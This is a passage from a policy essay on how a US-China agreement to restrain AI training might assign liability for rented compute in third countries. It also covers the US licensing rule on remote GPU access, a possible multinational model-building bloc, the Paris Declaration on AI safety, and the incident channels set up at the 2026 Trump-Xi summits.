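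An agreement would have to settle in advance which state answers in such a case. If liability depends on the customer's nationality, Beijing answers. It can give orders to a Chinese company but has no right to enter the building, and the company might also rent through a foreign subsidiary whose owner is hard to identify. If liability depends on who supplied the chips, Washington answers, and it can stop future deliveries to the operator. If liability depends on where the building is, Malaysia has to answer for itself, and the bloc arrangement doesn't help.

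Making both leaders liable would work only if neither could pass on part of the penalty. Suppose stopping the run takes a leader 3 units of effort, and an unresolved violation brings a penalty of 4. If the leaders split the penalty, each loses 2 by doing nothing, so both prefer to wait. If each owes the full 4, either would rather act alone than let the violation continue, though each may still hope the other moves first.

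The American government has begun to restrict such renting for its own reasons. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

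Washington wants to slow Chinese AI, but the licensing rule could also make it clearer who is responsible for what. Applying for a licence requires finding out who a data centre's customers are, which an investigator would need to know after an alarm. If officials refuse the licence, the Chinese company may train at home instead, where Beijing cannot disown the work. If they grant it, Washington can hardly claim to know nothing about the arrangement. The rule will not cover small amounts of rented computing or data centres with Chinese chips.

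China has little reason to help enforce a rule aimed at its own companies. Under a restraint agreement, it might accept a version that allowed renting as long as both governments knew about it.

### A third group that builds its own models

If countries other than the United States and China built frontier models together, as *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* proposes, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out a developer at or near the frontier.

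Such a project could join the agreement as a third player. One shared project would be easier to inspect than ten national ones, and its members would see its work from the inside. But with three leaders instead of two, a leader explaining a false alarm would have to convince two rivals. If each rival accepts an explanation 80 percent of the time, and they judge independently, both accept it 64 percent of the time, so the share of false alarms left unresolved rises from 20 to 36 percent.

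Washington might prefer to treat the project as part of its own bloc, and it would have some leverage because the project would probably need American-designed chips. The members would also have leverage if they included the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, because the American chip industry relies on all three.

No shared frontier project exists yet, but a political grouping has begun to form. On 9 November the leaders of nine countries signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also includes nine companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, but neither the American nor the Chinese government.

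The declaration sets no limit on training, but it contains several things that a restraint agreement would need and Pax Silica lacks. Developers commit to having a way to shut down their models, even during training. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive results of their safety evaluations in a standard format, and they recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and quickly sharing information about serious ones. A common classification could reduce false alarms without involving a bloc leader, because governments would mean the same thing by "incident".

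Japan and Britain signed in Paris and, six days later, in San Francisco, so they evidently see no contradiction between joint safety standards and an American supply-chain coalition. If Washington and Beijing negotiated limits on training, Japan and Britain would have reason to ask for their own seats instead of letting the United States negotiate for them.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed in 2026

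The two governments have met often this year. Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with a more pragmatic approach to AI, but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain.

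Expectations for the next summit were modest. The Washington Examiner reported that Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the two sides to try to agree on definitions of basic terms, such as "frontier model". Even that would help prevent later disputes over what counts as a violation.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two sides also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November.

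Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They remained far apart on civilian AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

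As reported, all these commitments concern the two governments' own conduct. Neither has publicly offered to answer for another country, and no ally has publicly asked to be represented. But the incident channel could carry a question about a third country's data centre as easily as one about an American or Chinese site. Before any agreement depended on Washington answering for an ally, it could test the arrangement at little risk by using the channel to explain an incident in an allied country, with that ally's consent.
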